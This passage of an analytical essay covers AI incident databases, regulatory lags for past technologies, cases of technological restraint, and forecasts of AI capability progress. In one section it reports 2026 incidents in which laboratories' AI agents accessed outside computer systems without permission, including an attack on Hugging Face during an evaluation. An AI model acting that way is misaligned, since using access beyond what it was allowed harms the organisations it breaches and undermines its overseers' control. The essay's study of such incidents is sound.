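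The editors' choices also affect the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and then searched the local press for older cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

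Most of the new entries describe older events. Only about a third of the first 120 or so are dated between May and July 2026, and some go back several years. The increase from 109 to 148 therefore mostly reflects how much work the editors did. Late entries can also hide growth, because editors will still be finding 2025 incidents years from now, as they already have for 2020.

A survey of organisations by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey provides one of the few figures with a proper denominator. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported any AI incident. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent in the affected organisations without spreading to a larger share of organisations. The survey relies on organisations to recognise and admit their own incidents, and it left out China.

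The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor depend on much of the same news coverage, so applying the two-list method to them would mostly estimate how many incidents journalists reported. It would not show how many incidents are missing from both. Insurance claims or the laboratories' internal logs would make a better second list, if researchers could see them.

Incident lists also capture sudden harms, like boiler explosions, much better than slow ones, like mesothelioma. If years of relying on chatbots gradually weakened people's skills, for example, there would be no single event to date or report. Researchers would have to follow heavy and light users over many years to detect that kind of harm.

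### How quickly laboratories disclosed incidents in 2026

The AI Incident Database also tracks reporting lag, the time between an incident and its first published report. For incidents inside AI laboratories, this lag depends heavily on who finds out first. In 2026, laboratories disclosed several cases in which their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had accessed external computer systems without permission.

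OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, covers an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three organisations, the earliest in April. In September, Press Trust of India reported another incident at OpenAI.

| Laboratory whose AI was involved | Date of event | First public disclosure | Delay |
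|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face attack) | 11–13 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | Three to five days |
| Anthropic (three organisations) | From April | 30 July, by Anthropic | Three to four months for the earliest |
| OpenAI (training run) | 20 September | By 25 September, by OpenAI | Five days at most |

In the July case, Hugging Face published first, and OpenAI took another four days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. The detailed reports, including one by the research group METR, came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. The short delay in the table therefore mostly reflects how quickly the victim, Hugging Face, noticed and reported the attack.

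Three cases are too few to show a trend. Truncation also makes recent delays look short, because incidents that nobody has disclosed yet are missing. Databases add further delay. Atherton notes that his roundup omits several late-July incidents involving AI agents because he processed them after the cutoff.

All three incidents happened while laboratories were testing or training their systems. They are evidence against the claim that AI will cause harm only after wide use, just as the *Washington*'s trial run was evidence against the same claim about steamboats. However, these weren't small trials. METR counted about 1,200 agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack.

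### Catastrophes that would leave no observers

The most extreme gap in an accident record would come from a catastrophe that left nobody to write it down. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people systematically underestimate the frequency of such events, including large asteroid impacts and eruptions of supervolcanoes. Estimates of these risks rely on how often the events happened in the past, but people can only exist on a planet whose past allowed them to. ("Anthropic" here means "relating to humans" and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

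Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a giant impact, and only one impact in ten leaves survivors. About 500 planets escape, and about 50 of the 500 that are hit still have inhabitants. If the inhabitants of all 550 planets compared their histories, they would find an impact on only 9% of the planets and would think impacts were less than a fifth as common as they really are.

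Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that people could never discover in their own past an event that wiped out all life. But he denies that this biases risk estimates the way survival bias does.

What people can infer from a record with no impacts depends on whether they should count their own existence as evidence. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. In one, impacts never happen. In the other, half of all planets suffer an impact that kills everyone on them. Survivors will see no past impacts in either case. If they take their existence for granted, the clean record is not evidence for either possibility, and they should still give the dangerous one a 50% chance.

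However, a planet's inhabitants are twice as likely to survive if impacts never happen. If they count their survival as evidence, the chance that they live in the dangerous world falls to one in three. An astronomer who picked one planet at the start and watched it survive would reach the same answer, so the inhabitants have no bias left to correct.

The second calculation seems more reasonable, although philosophers disagree about how to treat one's own existence as evidence. Wald's returning bombers were a biased sample of all the planes sent out. But the crew of a single bomber knows its own plane took off. Returning safely gives the crew some reason to think the mission was less dangerous than it had feared, even though a crew that was shot down could not have drawn any conclusion.

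The disagreement matters only for catastrophes that kill almost everyone, and mainly for those that could have happened many times before, such as asteroid impacts. Nobody has yet built an AI that could kill everyone, so the past frequency of AI catastrophes on that scale would be zero even if someone always survived to record them.

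## Histories of regulation and restraint

Deaths per mile travelled from steamboat explosions fell by almost three quarters after Congress passed a safety law in 1852. The law came 36 years after the first deadly explosion, but only 14 years after Congress's first, much weaker law. The claim that rules arrive after harms therefore depends on which events are chosen as the start and end of a history of regulation.

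### Two reasons for law to trail technology

The best-known version of the claim comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argues that while a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

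Collingridge's example was the car. An early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, a problem the commissioners could see and deal with. They could not have foreseen what cars would do to cities, and by the time those effects were clear, the cities depended on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early knowledge is poor partly because the technology is still changing, and many effects appear only once people use it on a large scale.

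Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes a "pacing problem" in which technology moves faster than governance (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, ASU News, 2018). His chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under none.

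In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), one of Marchant's examples is American air pollution law. Congress tied its requirements for cleaning up ozone to a particular standard and made no provision for a change in that standard, even though the same law told the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Marchant suggests remedies such as laws that expire unless legislators renew them, but another chapter warns that legislators often renew such laws without much thought.

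Collingridge's dilemma differs from Marchant's pacing problem. Even a parliament that could legislate overnight would face Collingridge's dilemma, because it still wouldn't know what to forbid. Collingridge therefore wanted societies to choose technologies they could easily correct, such as many small power stations instead of a few enormous ones. Marchant's pacing problem is that lawmaking is slow, which would be true even if everyone understood the harm from the start.

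Marchant supports his claim with data series such as the growth of computing power, with evidence that rule-making has slowed, and with the opinions of experts who think the law is struggling. None of this measures how long the law took to respond to a particular danger.

### Four dates for six technologies

This section measures the lags between four events. The *first warning* is the first public report or demonstration of the danger. *Accepted evidence* comes when an official inquiry or a leading scientific body treats the danger as real. The *first rule* is the first significant restriction aimed at the danger, and the *effective rule* is the first one followed by a large fall in the harm or in people's exposure to it.

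| Case | First warning | Accepted evidence | First rule | Effective rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, US | 1816, first deadly explosion | 1836, Franklin Institute report | 1838, first federal law | 1852, second federal law |
| Cars, US | 1899, first recorded pedestrian death | 1924, national safety conference | 1901, Connecticut speed limits | 1966, federal vehicle safety law |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898, factory inspector's report | 1930, government study of workers | 1931, factory dust rules | 1969, wider workplace rules |
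| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, Molina and Rowland's paper | 1976, US National Academy of Sciences report | 1978, US ban on most aerosol uses | 1987, Montreal Protocol |
| Nuclear power, US | 1947, reactor safety committee | 1957, official study of a major accident | 1954, licensing law | 1980, reforms after Three Mile Island |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1973, scientists' open letter | None | 1976, research guidelines | 1976, but no harm to measure |

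Depending on the dates used, the median lag in these cases is anywhere from one year to more than 34.

| Interval | Median lag (years) | Range (years) |
|---|---|---|
| First warning to first rule | 5.5 | 2 to 33 |
| First warning to effective rule | 34.5 | 3 to 71 |
| Accepted evidence to first rule | 1 | −23 to 2 |
| Accepted evidence to effective rule | 23 | 11 to 42 |

(The last two rows leave out recombinant DNA, which has no date for accepted evidence.) Six famous cases can't establish a typical lag, but in these cases governments usually made some rule soon after accepting the evidence and took much longer to get one that worked. People who disagree about whether regulators are slow or quick may therefore be describing the same events.

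The measured lag between a warning and regulation depends on which rule is counted, as British asbestos rules show. The 1931 regulations covered factories that made asbestos products but not most of the builders and shipyard workers who used them. The 1969 regulations covered far more workplaces, and Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The lag from first warning is 71 years if counted to the 1969 regulations and 101 years if counted to the ban.

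Several other dates are debatable. Oregon legislated against aerosols containing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1975, and counting that law would shorten the lag between warning and first rule from four years to one. Scientists were still arguing over the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. A 1988 report settled much of that argument, and if accepted evidence is dated from that report, the effective rule came a year before the evidence was accepted.

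The date of the effective rule is the hardest to establish, because harm can fall for reasons other than regulation. American road deaths per mile fell by more than three quarters between 1921 and 1966, before any federal vehicle standards. British exposure to asbestos probably peaked in 1967, two years before the regulations listed in the table as the effective rule.

The table shows that rules do not always come after harms. In 1974, before recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) had hurt anyone, leading biologists asked colleagues to stop some experiments with it. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines two years later, and relaxed them as experience suggested that most of the work was safe. Few laboratories could do the experiments then, many relied on the same funder, and they lost little by waiting. Asbestos, by contrast, had become a large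 industry long before the government acted.

### Studies that begin with the damage

The fullest collection of slow responses to warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume of a project that began in 2001. The first volume had 14 case studies, including asbestos, ozone-depleting chemicals and mad cow disease. The second added others, such as leaded petrol and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. According to slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health group, the case studies covered when the first plausible warning came, what societies did with the knowledge, and what acting or not acting would have cost.

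The agency found that the evidence had justified much earlier action in nine historical cases covered by the second volume. It also found that businesses were slow to respond and sometimes obstructive. But the editors and their advisers chose the topics, and the agency acknowledges that most of the cases are "false negatives", in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action.

A collection of cases chosen because they ended in serious harm can't show how often governments act late. Suppose governments face 100 real dangers, acting early on 60 and late on 40. Serious harm is prevented in 55 of the early cases and none of the late ones. A researcher who looks only at serious harms will find 45 cases, 40 of them late, and governments will appear to act late 89% of the time instead of 40%.

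Hindsight also affects the date of the first recorded warning. A historian who knows that asbestos killed thousands of people can search old reports for the earliest hint of danger and find a factory inspector's remarks from 1898. Nobody makes the same search for dusts that turned out to be harmless. Without knowing how many warnings of similar quality proved false, a reader can't tell whether the government of 1898 ignored good evidence or one of many weak signals. Lost documents can have the opposite effect, by hiding even earlier warnings. The agency asked the first volume's contributors to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. That makes the judgments fairer, but the cases were still chosen with hindsight.

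Successful prevention is also hard to recognise. According to edie, one candidate for a future study of false alarms was the millennium bug, a fault that could make computers misread the year 2000. Programmers spent years repairing old software, and very little went wrong on the day, either because the repairs worked or because the danger was small. Some countries that spent little on repairs also had few failures, which suggests that part of the effort was unnecessary, but they may have benefited from software that companies elsewhere had fixed.

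### The search for false alarms

For its first volume, the European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to suggest precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is a later, more systematic search for such cases. Hansen and Tickner describe that search in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's second volume.

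The researchers counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk wasn't there. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from industry, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. This produced 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of publications. They checked each against reviews by international scientific bodies where these existed, then national reviews, then journal articles.

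Only four of the 88 passed, and only two of those, saccharin and irradiated food, involved restricting a product. The US government required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a process that appears not to matter in humans. Regulators were reluctant to allow irradiated food, which later reviews found safe to eat. In the third case, the US government set out in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The programme vaccinated 40 million people and led to some deaths. The fourth case was a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned as severely as the year before.

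About a third of the 88 alleged false alarms turned out to be real risks. Critics made a different mistake about bacon when they called the alarm over nitrites a baseless scare. Nitrites can form cancer-causing chemicals, but they also prevent botulism, so instead of banning them, regulators had required lower levels and an added ingredient that blocks the harmful reaction.

In another third of the cases, Hansen and Tickner thought the science was still unsettled, so they did not count them as false alarms. If all of these roughly 29 cases were really harmless, the total would be about 33 false alarms, or 38% of the list, instead of 5%. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify cases differently, and their standard of proof is reasonable for deciding what has been proved. It is less suited to estimating how often regulators are wrong, because every doubtful case counts in the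 regulators' favour.

Neither percentage is an error rate for regulation, because the 88 cases are published complaints, not a sample of rules. The count supports the conclusion that critics' published lists contain many bad examples, which is narrower than Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They also suggest that regulators have concentrated on avoiding false alarms and so missed more real dangers. If so, the low count of false alarms partly reflects regulators' reluctance to act, and might not hold under a more precautionary policy.

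### Costs that nobody records

A needless rule can do damage as hard to see as a disaster prevented by a good rule. If a company abandons a useful drug because approval would cost too much, no patient knows to complain. Someone looking for needless rules will mostly find those that governments later repealed, or that hurt people organised enough to protest.

In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), the technology policy scholar Calestous Juma argued that people often oppose a new technology because they expect to lose income, status or a way of life, even when they present their objections as concerns about safety. American dairy farmers, for example, persuaded Congress to tax margarine in 1886, and some states required sellers to dye it pink. In a more recent case, the developer of a genetically modified salmon first approached US regulators in 1995 and received approval in 2015. Juma thought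 governments should weigh the risks of going without a technology as well as those of adopting it.

Most of the products in Juma's book, including coffee, tractors and mechanical refrigeration, eventually succeeded, so his cases can't show how often resistance to a new product succeeds. They are better evidence that rules can come early and still be harmful. In a list of regulatory lags, such rules would look like good performance.

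### Technologies that people held back from

AI Impacts has looked for cases in which opponents won, at least for a time. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading related work. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases the researchers have investigated and others they have not, such as airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

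The first of the three is geoengineering, which here means putting particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by Rick Korzekwa, estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented much of the research, and opponents cite the lack of research as a reason not to go ahead. The restraint depended partly on a few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

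The second is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Korzekwa thinks these might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier. The ethics boards that review such trials can expect blame if a volunteer dies but little credit for a faster vaccine. The restraint was partial, since researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018.

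The third is nuclear power, where the two research groups disagree. Korzekwa says safety regulation made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Hansen and Tickner attribute the industry's decline mainly to economics. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had delayed or cancelled many of their 191 planned reactors. Inflation had raised the cost of borrowing, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Utilities cut back on coal plants too, which supports the economic explanation. But high construction costs hit nuclear plants hardest, and if regulation caused part of those costs, restraint may still have contributed to the decline.

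Korzekwa's biggest doubt about all three cases is whether anyone developing the technology could have kept much of its value. Cooling the planet would benefit billions of people, but whoever paid for it could not charge them. If nobody could have kept much of the value, the cases are weak evidence about whether people can resist a technology that would make them rich, and AI companies clearly expect to make money from AI.

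The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, including some that many at the time thought inevitable. He had collected about 160 candidate cases, though he noted that many needed much more investigation. He thinks historians probably underestimate how common restraint is, because a technology that nobody deployed is hard to study. He doesn't claim that restraining advanced AI would be easy, or even wise.

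Cases of technological restraint are hard to identify, partly because documents are missing. Officials who decide against starting a programme may never write down why, and military plans can stay secret for decades. Even with good documents, a historian has to show that the technology would have worked and that caution stopped it. An abandoned weapon may simply have been too expensive. As a result, lists of such cases can omit real ones and include doubtful ones.

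Countries can also appear to show restraint when they have not. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Western governments began to understand the programme's scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. A researcher in the 1980s could have mistakenly counted the Soviet case as a success for restraint.

Confirming 160 cases of restraint would show that strong incentives don't make a technology inevitable. Estimating a base rate would also require a count of the technologies that people had similar reasons to build and did build.

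Nuclear power may also be easier to restrain than AI. Korzekwa points out that a half-built reactor is easy to spot, whereas a data centre training a dangerous AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. Limiting the number of reactors also slowed their development, because builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper and safer. Restrictions on selling AI might slow its development less, since laboratories could still use their own models.

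### When the AI laws take effect

AI laws have several dates too. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties begin in stages. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponing the duties for "high-risk" uses took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties were due to apply. New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models, starts on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

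| Rule | Adopted | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI analysis of job interviews on video | August 2019 | January 2020 |
| EU, banned uses of AI | June 2024 | February 2025 |
| EU, general-purpose AI models | June 2024 | August 2025 |
| Illinois, discrimination by AI in employment | August 2024 | January 2026 |
| California, frontier models | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York, frontier models | December 2025 | January 2027 |
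| EU, high-risk uses such as hiring | June 2024 | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk AI in regulated products | June 2024 | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

For discrimination, these rules are late measured from either starting date. In 1986, two lecturers at St George's, a London medical school, drew attention to a computer program that marked down women and applicants with non-European names. An official inquiry confirmed the discrimination in 1988. The program was far simpler than modern AI, but it raised the same problem of software copying the prejudice in past decisions. Illinois's 2020 law came 32 years after the inquiry and only required employers to tell applicants about the AI, explain how it worked and get their consent. The EU's duties for hiring software will come almost 40 years after the inquiry. Yet British law had banned racial and sexual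 discrimination since the 1970s, and the inquiry applied that law to the program. Counting only laws that mention AI misses general laws like this one, which can be in place before the technology exists.

How long regulators took to address loss of human control over AI depends on the starting date. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to stop a machine whose purpose differed from what they really wanted. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, which require developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks, began 65 years later, a longer delay than for any first rule in the historical table. They began two years and eight months after the release of ChatGPT, a third of the time between Fulton's first commercial steamboat and the first deadly boiler explosion. If the starting date is accepted evidence of a catastrophe, the duties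 are early, because no such catastrophe has happened.

The EU and California rules were also in force before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the first rules for this kind of incident came early. But the attack is a reason to doubt that they are effective. California's law mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Nobody can yet say whether any existing law will prove effective against these dangers or, if not, when an effective one will arrive.

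Governments can also move quickly after a scandal. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties added a ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The ban starts in December 2026, about nine years after fake sexual videos of celebrities began spreading online, but less than a year after users of the chatbot Grok caused an international outcry by making sexualised images of real people.

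For takeoff speed, the time needed to make a rule matters more than whether past rules were late. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties, which cover uses such as hiring, will apply more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed the act in April 2021. Davidson's median estimate for a capability takeoff was about three years. To apply by the end of such a takeoff, a rule that took as long as the EU's would have to be under way more than three years before the takeoff began. California's frontier law imposed its first duties about a year after it was introduced, but it requires much less of developers. Congress's 1838 steamboat law was likewise easier to pass than the later one that worked.

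## Forecasting tests of rules drawn from history

People usually defend a rule about technology with the same cases that suggested it. A harder test is to fix the rule, use it to predict later data that were held back, and check the predictions against them. Researchers call this hindcasting. It is a weaker test than a real forecast, because someone who already knows the outcome can choose a rule that is bound to pass, but researchers don't have to wait twenty years for the result.

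Even a quick test can expose a bad rule. Comin and Hobijn found that technologies invented ten years later took 4.3 fewer years to reach countries. They date cars from 1885 and give them an average lag of 46 years, so the rule predicts a lag of about 16 years for solar power, invented in 1954. Fink and colleagues later estimated 56 years. The rule also predicts a lag of zero for anything invented around 1992 and negative lags after that, so it can't hold for recent technologies, however well it fits the ones it was drawn from.

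### Forecasting the cost of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a simple rule on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. The rule is that a technology's cost changes by roughly the same percentage every year, apart from random shocks. If *y* is the logarithm of the cost,

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

where *μ* is the average yearly change and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. This is called a random walk with drift. After an unusually good or bad year, the cost has no tendency to return to its old trend line, so the forecaster simply starts again from the new level.

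To make a forecast, the researchers averaged the changes of the last *m* years and assumed that the cost would keep changing at that rate for another *τ* years. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and the average itself is slightly off, which adds the same mistake every year. Measured in units of *K*², the expected squared error is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term comes from the new shocks, and the *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated average. The fraction in front accounts for estimating *K* from the same few years. The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock.

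| Past yearly changes used | 1 year ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

A longer record helps most with distant forecasts, where a small mistake in the average has many years to build up.

For the main test, Farmer and Lafond used only the five most recent changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. These contain far less information than 6,391 independent forecasts would, because forecasts made in 1980 and 1981 for the same technology share most of their data. The researchers allowed for this by generating artificial cost histories from their model and running the same forecasts on those.

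The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, which the simple version ignores. Correcting for this, using the same value for every technology, made the predicted errors match the actual ones. Farmer and Lafond chose that value to fit the errors, so the match in size isn't an independent test. It is still impressive that one value worked for nearly every horizon up to 20 years. With the correction, a typical ten-year forecast of solar panel prices, based on 33 years of data, is wrong by a factor of about two.

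Forecasts based on longer records did better, at least up to the 16 years that the main comparison covered. This is expected if technologies improve at a steady rate. Beyond about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few records are long enough to test this.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this rule, in which costs fall with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall with the total amount produced so far. Wright's law did only slightly better, and when one rule was badly wrong, the other usually was too. The two give the same predictions if total production grows exponentially, as it roughly has for many technologies. It is therefore hard to tell from past data what would happen to AI if investment stopped growing. Progress would continue at the same rate under the time-based rule but slow down under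 Wright's law.

### The thirteen technologies left out

Most of Farmer and Lafond's data came from a Santa Fe Institute database that researchers had built by searching the literature. The researchers included a technology mainly because someone had published its costs. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 technologies. They then dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including crude oil, American corn and nuclear electricity.

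This makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but it uses some of the hidden data to choose which technologies to test. Nobody in 1970 could have dropped nuclear power for failing to get cheaper. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. The hindcasts show how predictable progress is once a technology is known to improve, and they probably make technology in general look more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they left out half of the 53 technologies at random, but that doesn't test the effect of leaving out the 13.

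The 53 technologies are also an odd sample to compare with AI. They include 39 chemicals and metals, and much of the chemical data stops around 1972 because it comes from a book published that year. Costs fell by the equivalent of more than 30% a year for only five: transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. A steady trend in the price of a product like polystyrene is weak evidence about AI, which improves many times as fast.

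### Estimating rates of progress from patents

Researchers have reliable measurements of progress for only about 30 areas of technology, which account for less than 15% of US patents. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to estimate progress in the rest from patent citations.

The researchers began with about 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. The patent office had classified them under both an American and an international system, and the researchers grouped patents that shared a class in both systems. This gave 1,757 groups of at least 100 patents each, such as semiconductor devices and candles, which together contain 97% of the patents.

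Patents cite earlier patents, and a patent is central if many chains of citations between other patents pass through it. Technologies with more central patents tend to improve faster, possibly because they benefit more from advances elsewhere. In earlier work on the 30 measured technologies, a version of this centrality measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the improvement rate, so it accounted for about 64% of the variation. Singh and his coauthors fitted a line to those 30 technologies and used it to estimate an improvement rate for every group.

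More than 60% of the 1,757 groups have estimated improvement rates below 12.5% a year, and only 201 (11%) improve faster than integrated circuits, which improve by 36.5% a year. But among computing and communications technologies, 106 of 174 (61%) improve faster than integrated circuits. Whether very fast progress looks normal for AI therefore depends on whether the reference class is all technologies or only computing and communications.

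The 20 fastest groups all relate to software, and the estimate for network management is 229% a year. But Singh and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely measured performance in software. These estimates are therefore among the hardest to check.

Patent data have their own biases. They omit inventions kept secret, as Moser found with the chemists of 1851, and would also omit an AI laboratory's secret training method. *Prediction of Emerging Technologies Based on Analysis of the U.S. Patent Citation* (2012) notes that patent laws and patent examiners' habits also affect who cites whom. To reduce this problem, Singh and his coauthors compared each patent's position in the citation network with its position in 1,000 randomly rewired networks that kept the age, field and number of its citations the same. This corrects for much of the difference in citation habits but not for the absence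 of unpatented inventions.

Excluding small groups removes only about 2% of the patents but more than 11,000 groups, some of which may be important new technologies. The method also can't find sudden jumps because it assumes that each technology improves at a constant rate, though it can help estimate how fast technologies usually improve.

### How little five cases exclude

Arguments about AI often rely on a few general-purpose technologies. Someone who lists five of them and sees that none doubled the world's output within ten years of its invention might naturally conclude that such technologies almost never do.

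Five cases are too few to support that conclusion. If the true frequency is *p*, the chance that none of the five does it is (1 − *p*)⁵, which falls to 5% when *p* reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. So the 95% upper bound on the frequency is about 45%, even though it never happened in the sample.

| Cases, none of which did it | 95% upper bound on the frequency |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
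| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The bound shows only how weakly the five cases constrain the true frequency. It isn't an estimate, and a forecaster may have other good reasons to think the frequency is much lower. The constraint is even weaker if the cases aren't independent. Computers run on electricity, for instance, and if the five cases carry only as much information as three independent ones, the bound rises to 63%. The bound also assumes that the cases are a random sample, which famous technologies are not.

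### The AI jump of September 2024

AI Impacts finished its count of jumps in April 2020, so later progress in AI can be used to test its rule that large jumps are rare. One suitable measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests into one number. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 has a score of 125.8 for March 2023. The best score therefore rose by 4.2 points in the 1.27 years before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.3 points a year. On 12 September 2024, 0.23 years later, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The better of the two, o1-mini, scored 136.4. By AI Impacts' formula, the size of this jump is

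(136.4 − 130.0)/3.3 − 0.23 = 1.7 years

Using o1-preview instead gives 1.4 years. A later table from Epoch AI, with slightly different scores for the same models, gives 2.0 years for o1-mini. All of these figures are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for recording a jump.

The result depends heavily on the slow period before it. GPT-4 was unusually good when it came out, so measuring from its release makes the earlier trend look slow. Measuring from December 2021, when the best model in the table scored about 109, gives an earlier rate of 8.3 points a year and a jump of only about six months.

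Small errors in the scores also matter. In the later table, the next model to take the lead after GPT-4 came almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points higher. GPT-4 Turbo then gained 1.1 points, which the formula counts as a jump of 3.2 years, larger than o1-mini's. With the earlier table's scores, the formula gives GPT-4 Turbo a jump of less than nine months. The 90% interval for GPT-4's score in the later table runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score was 129.2, progress before September 2024 was slow enough to put o1-mini ten years ahead. That seems unlikely, but the data don't completely rule it out.

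Finding no ten-year jump is also only weak evidence that such jumps are rare, because the index covers only about three and a half years, from GPT-4 to September 2026. Even if the chance of a ten-year jump were 58% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

### A change of speed without a large jump

The bigger change was in the speed of progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In an earlier analysis, it estimated that progress became 90% faster from April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, so these models may explain only part of the speedup.

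These descriptions cover scores that Epoch AI had already seen. Hiding the later scores gives a rough hindcast. A forecaster in June 2024 who extended the average rate since GPT-4, calculated from the later table, would have predicted a best score of about 137 for September 2026. The actual best score was 167, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A similar forecast made in August 2025, using the average rate since o1-mini, would have been 166.

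The June 2024 forecast would have been more accurate if it had used only the data from February to June 2024, when the best score rose at about 11 points a year. Extending that rate gives 155. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records usually improve forecasts, but this is only true if the rate of progress stays about the same. A forecaster can't easily tell whether a few fast months are noise or the start of a new trend.

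By September 2026 the best score was about ten years ahead of the trend from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although no single release had added more than a few years to that lead. AI Impacts' method would not count this as a ten-year jump, because it switches to a faster trend after two fast steps in a row. That is reasonable for counting jumps, but it misses a change that leaves people much less time to prepare.

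Another measure shows a similar change. METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this length doubled about every 196 days over the full record from 2019, but every 89 days from 2024. METR later corrected an error that had raised the results for recent models by up to a quarter, and other estimates since then put the doubling time at about four months. Epoch AI estimates a much smaller speed-up in METR's data, of 40% from October 2024, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR also considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the doubling time is still getting shorter.

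### Is ten years the right threshold?

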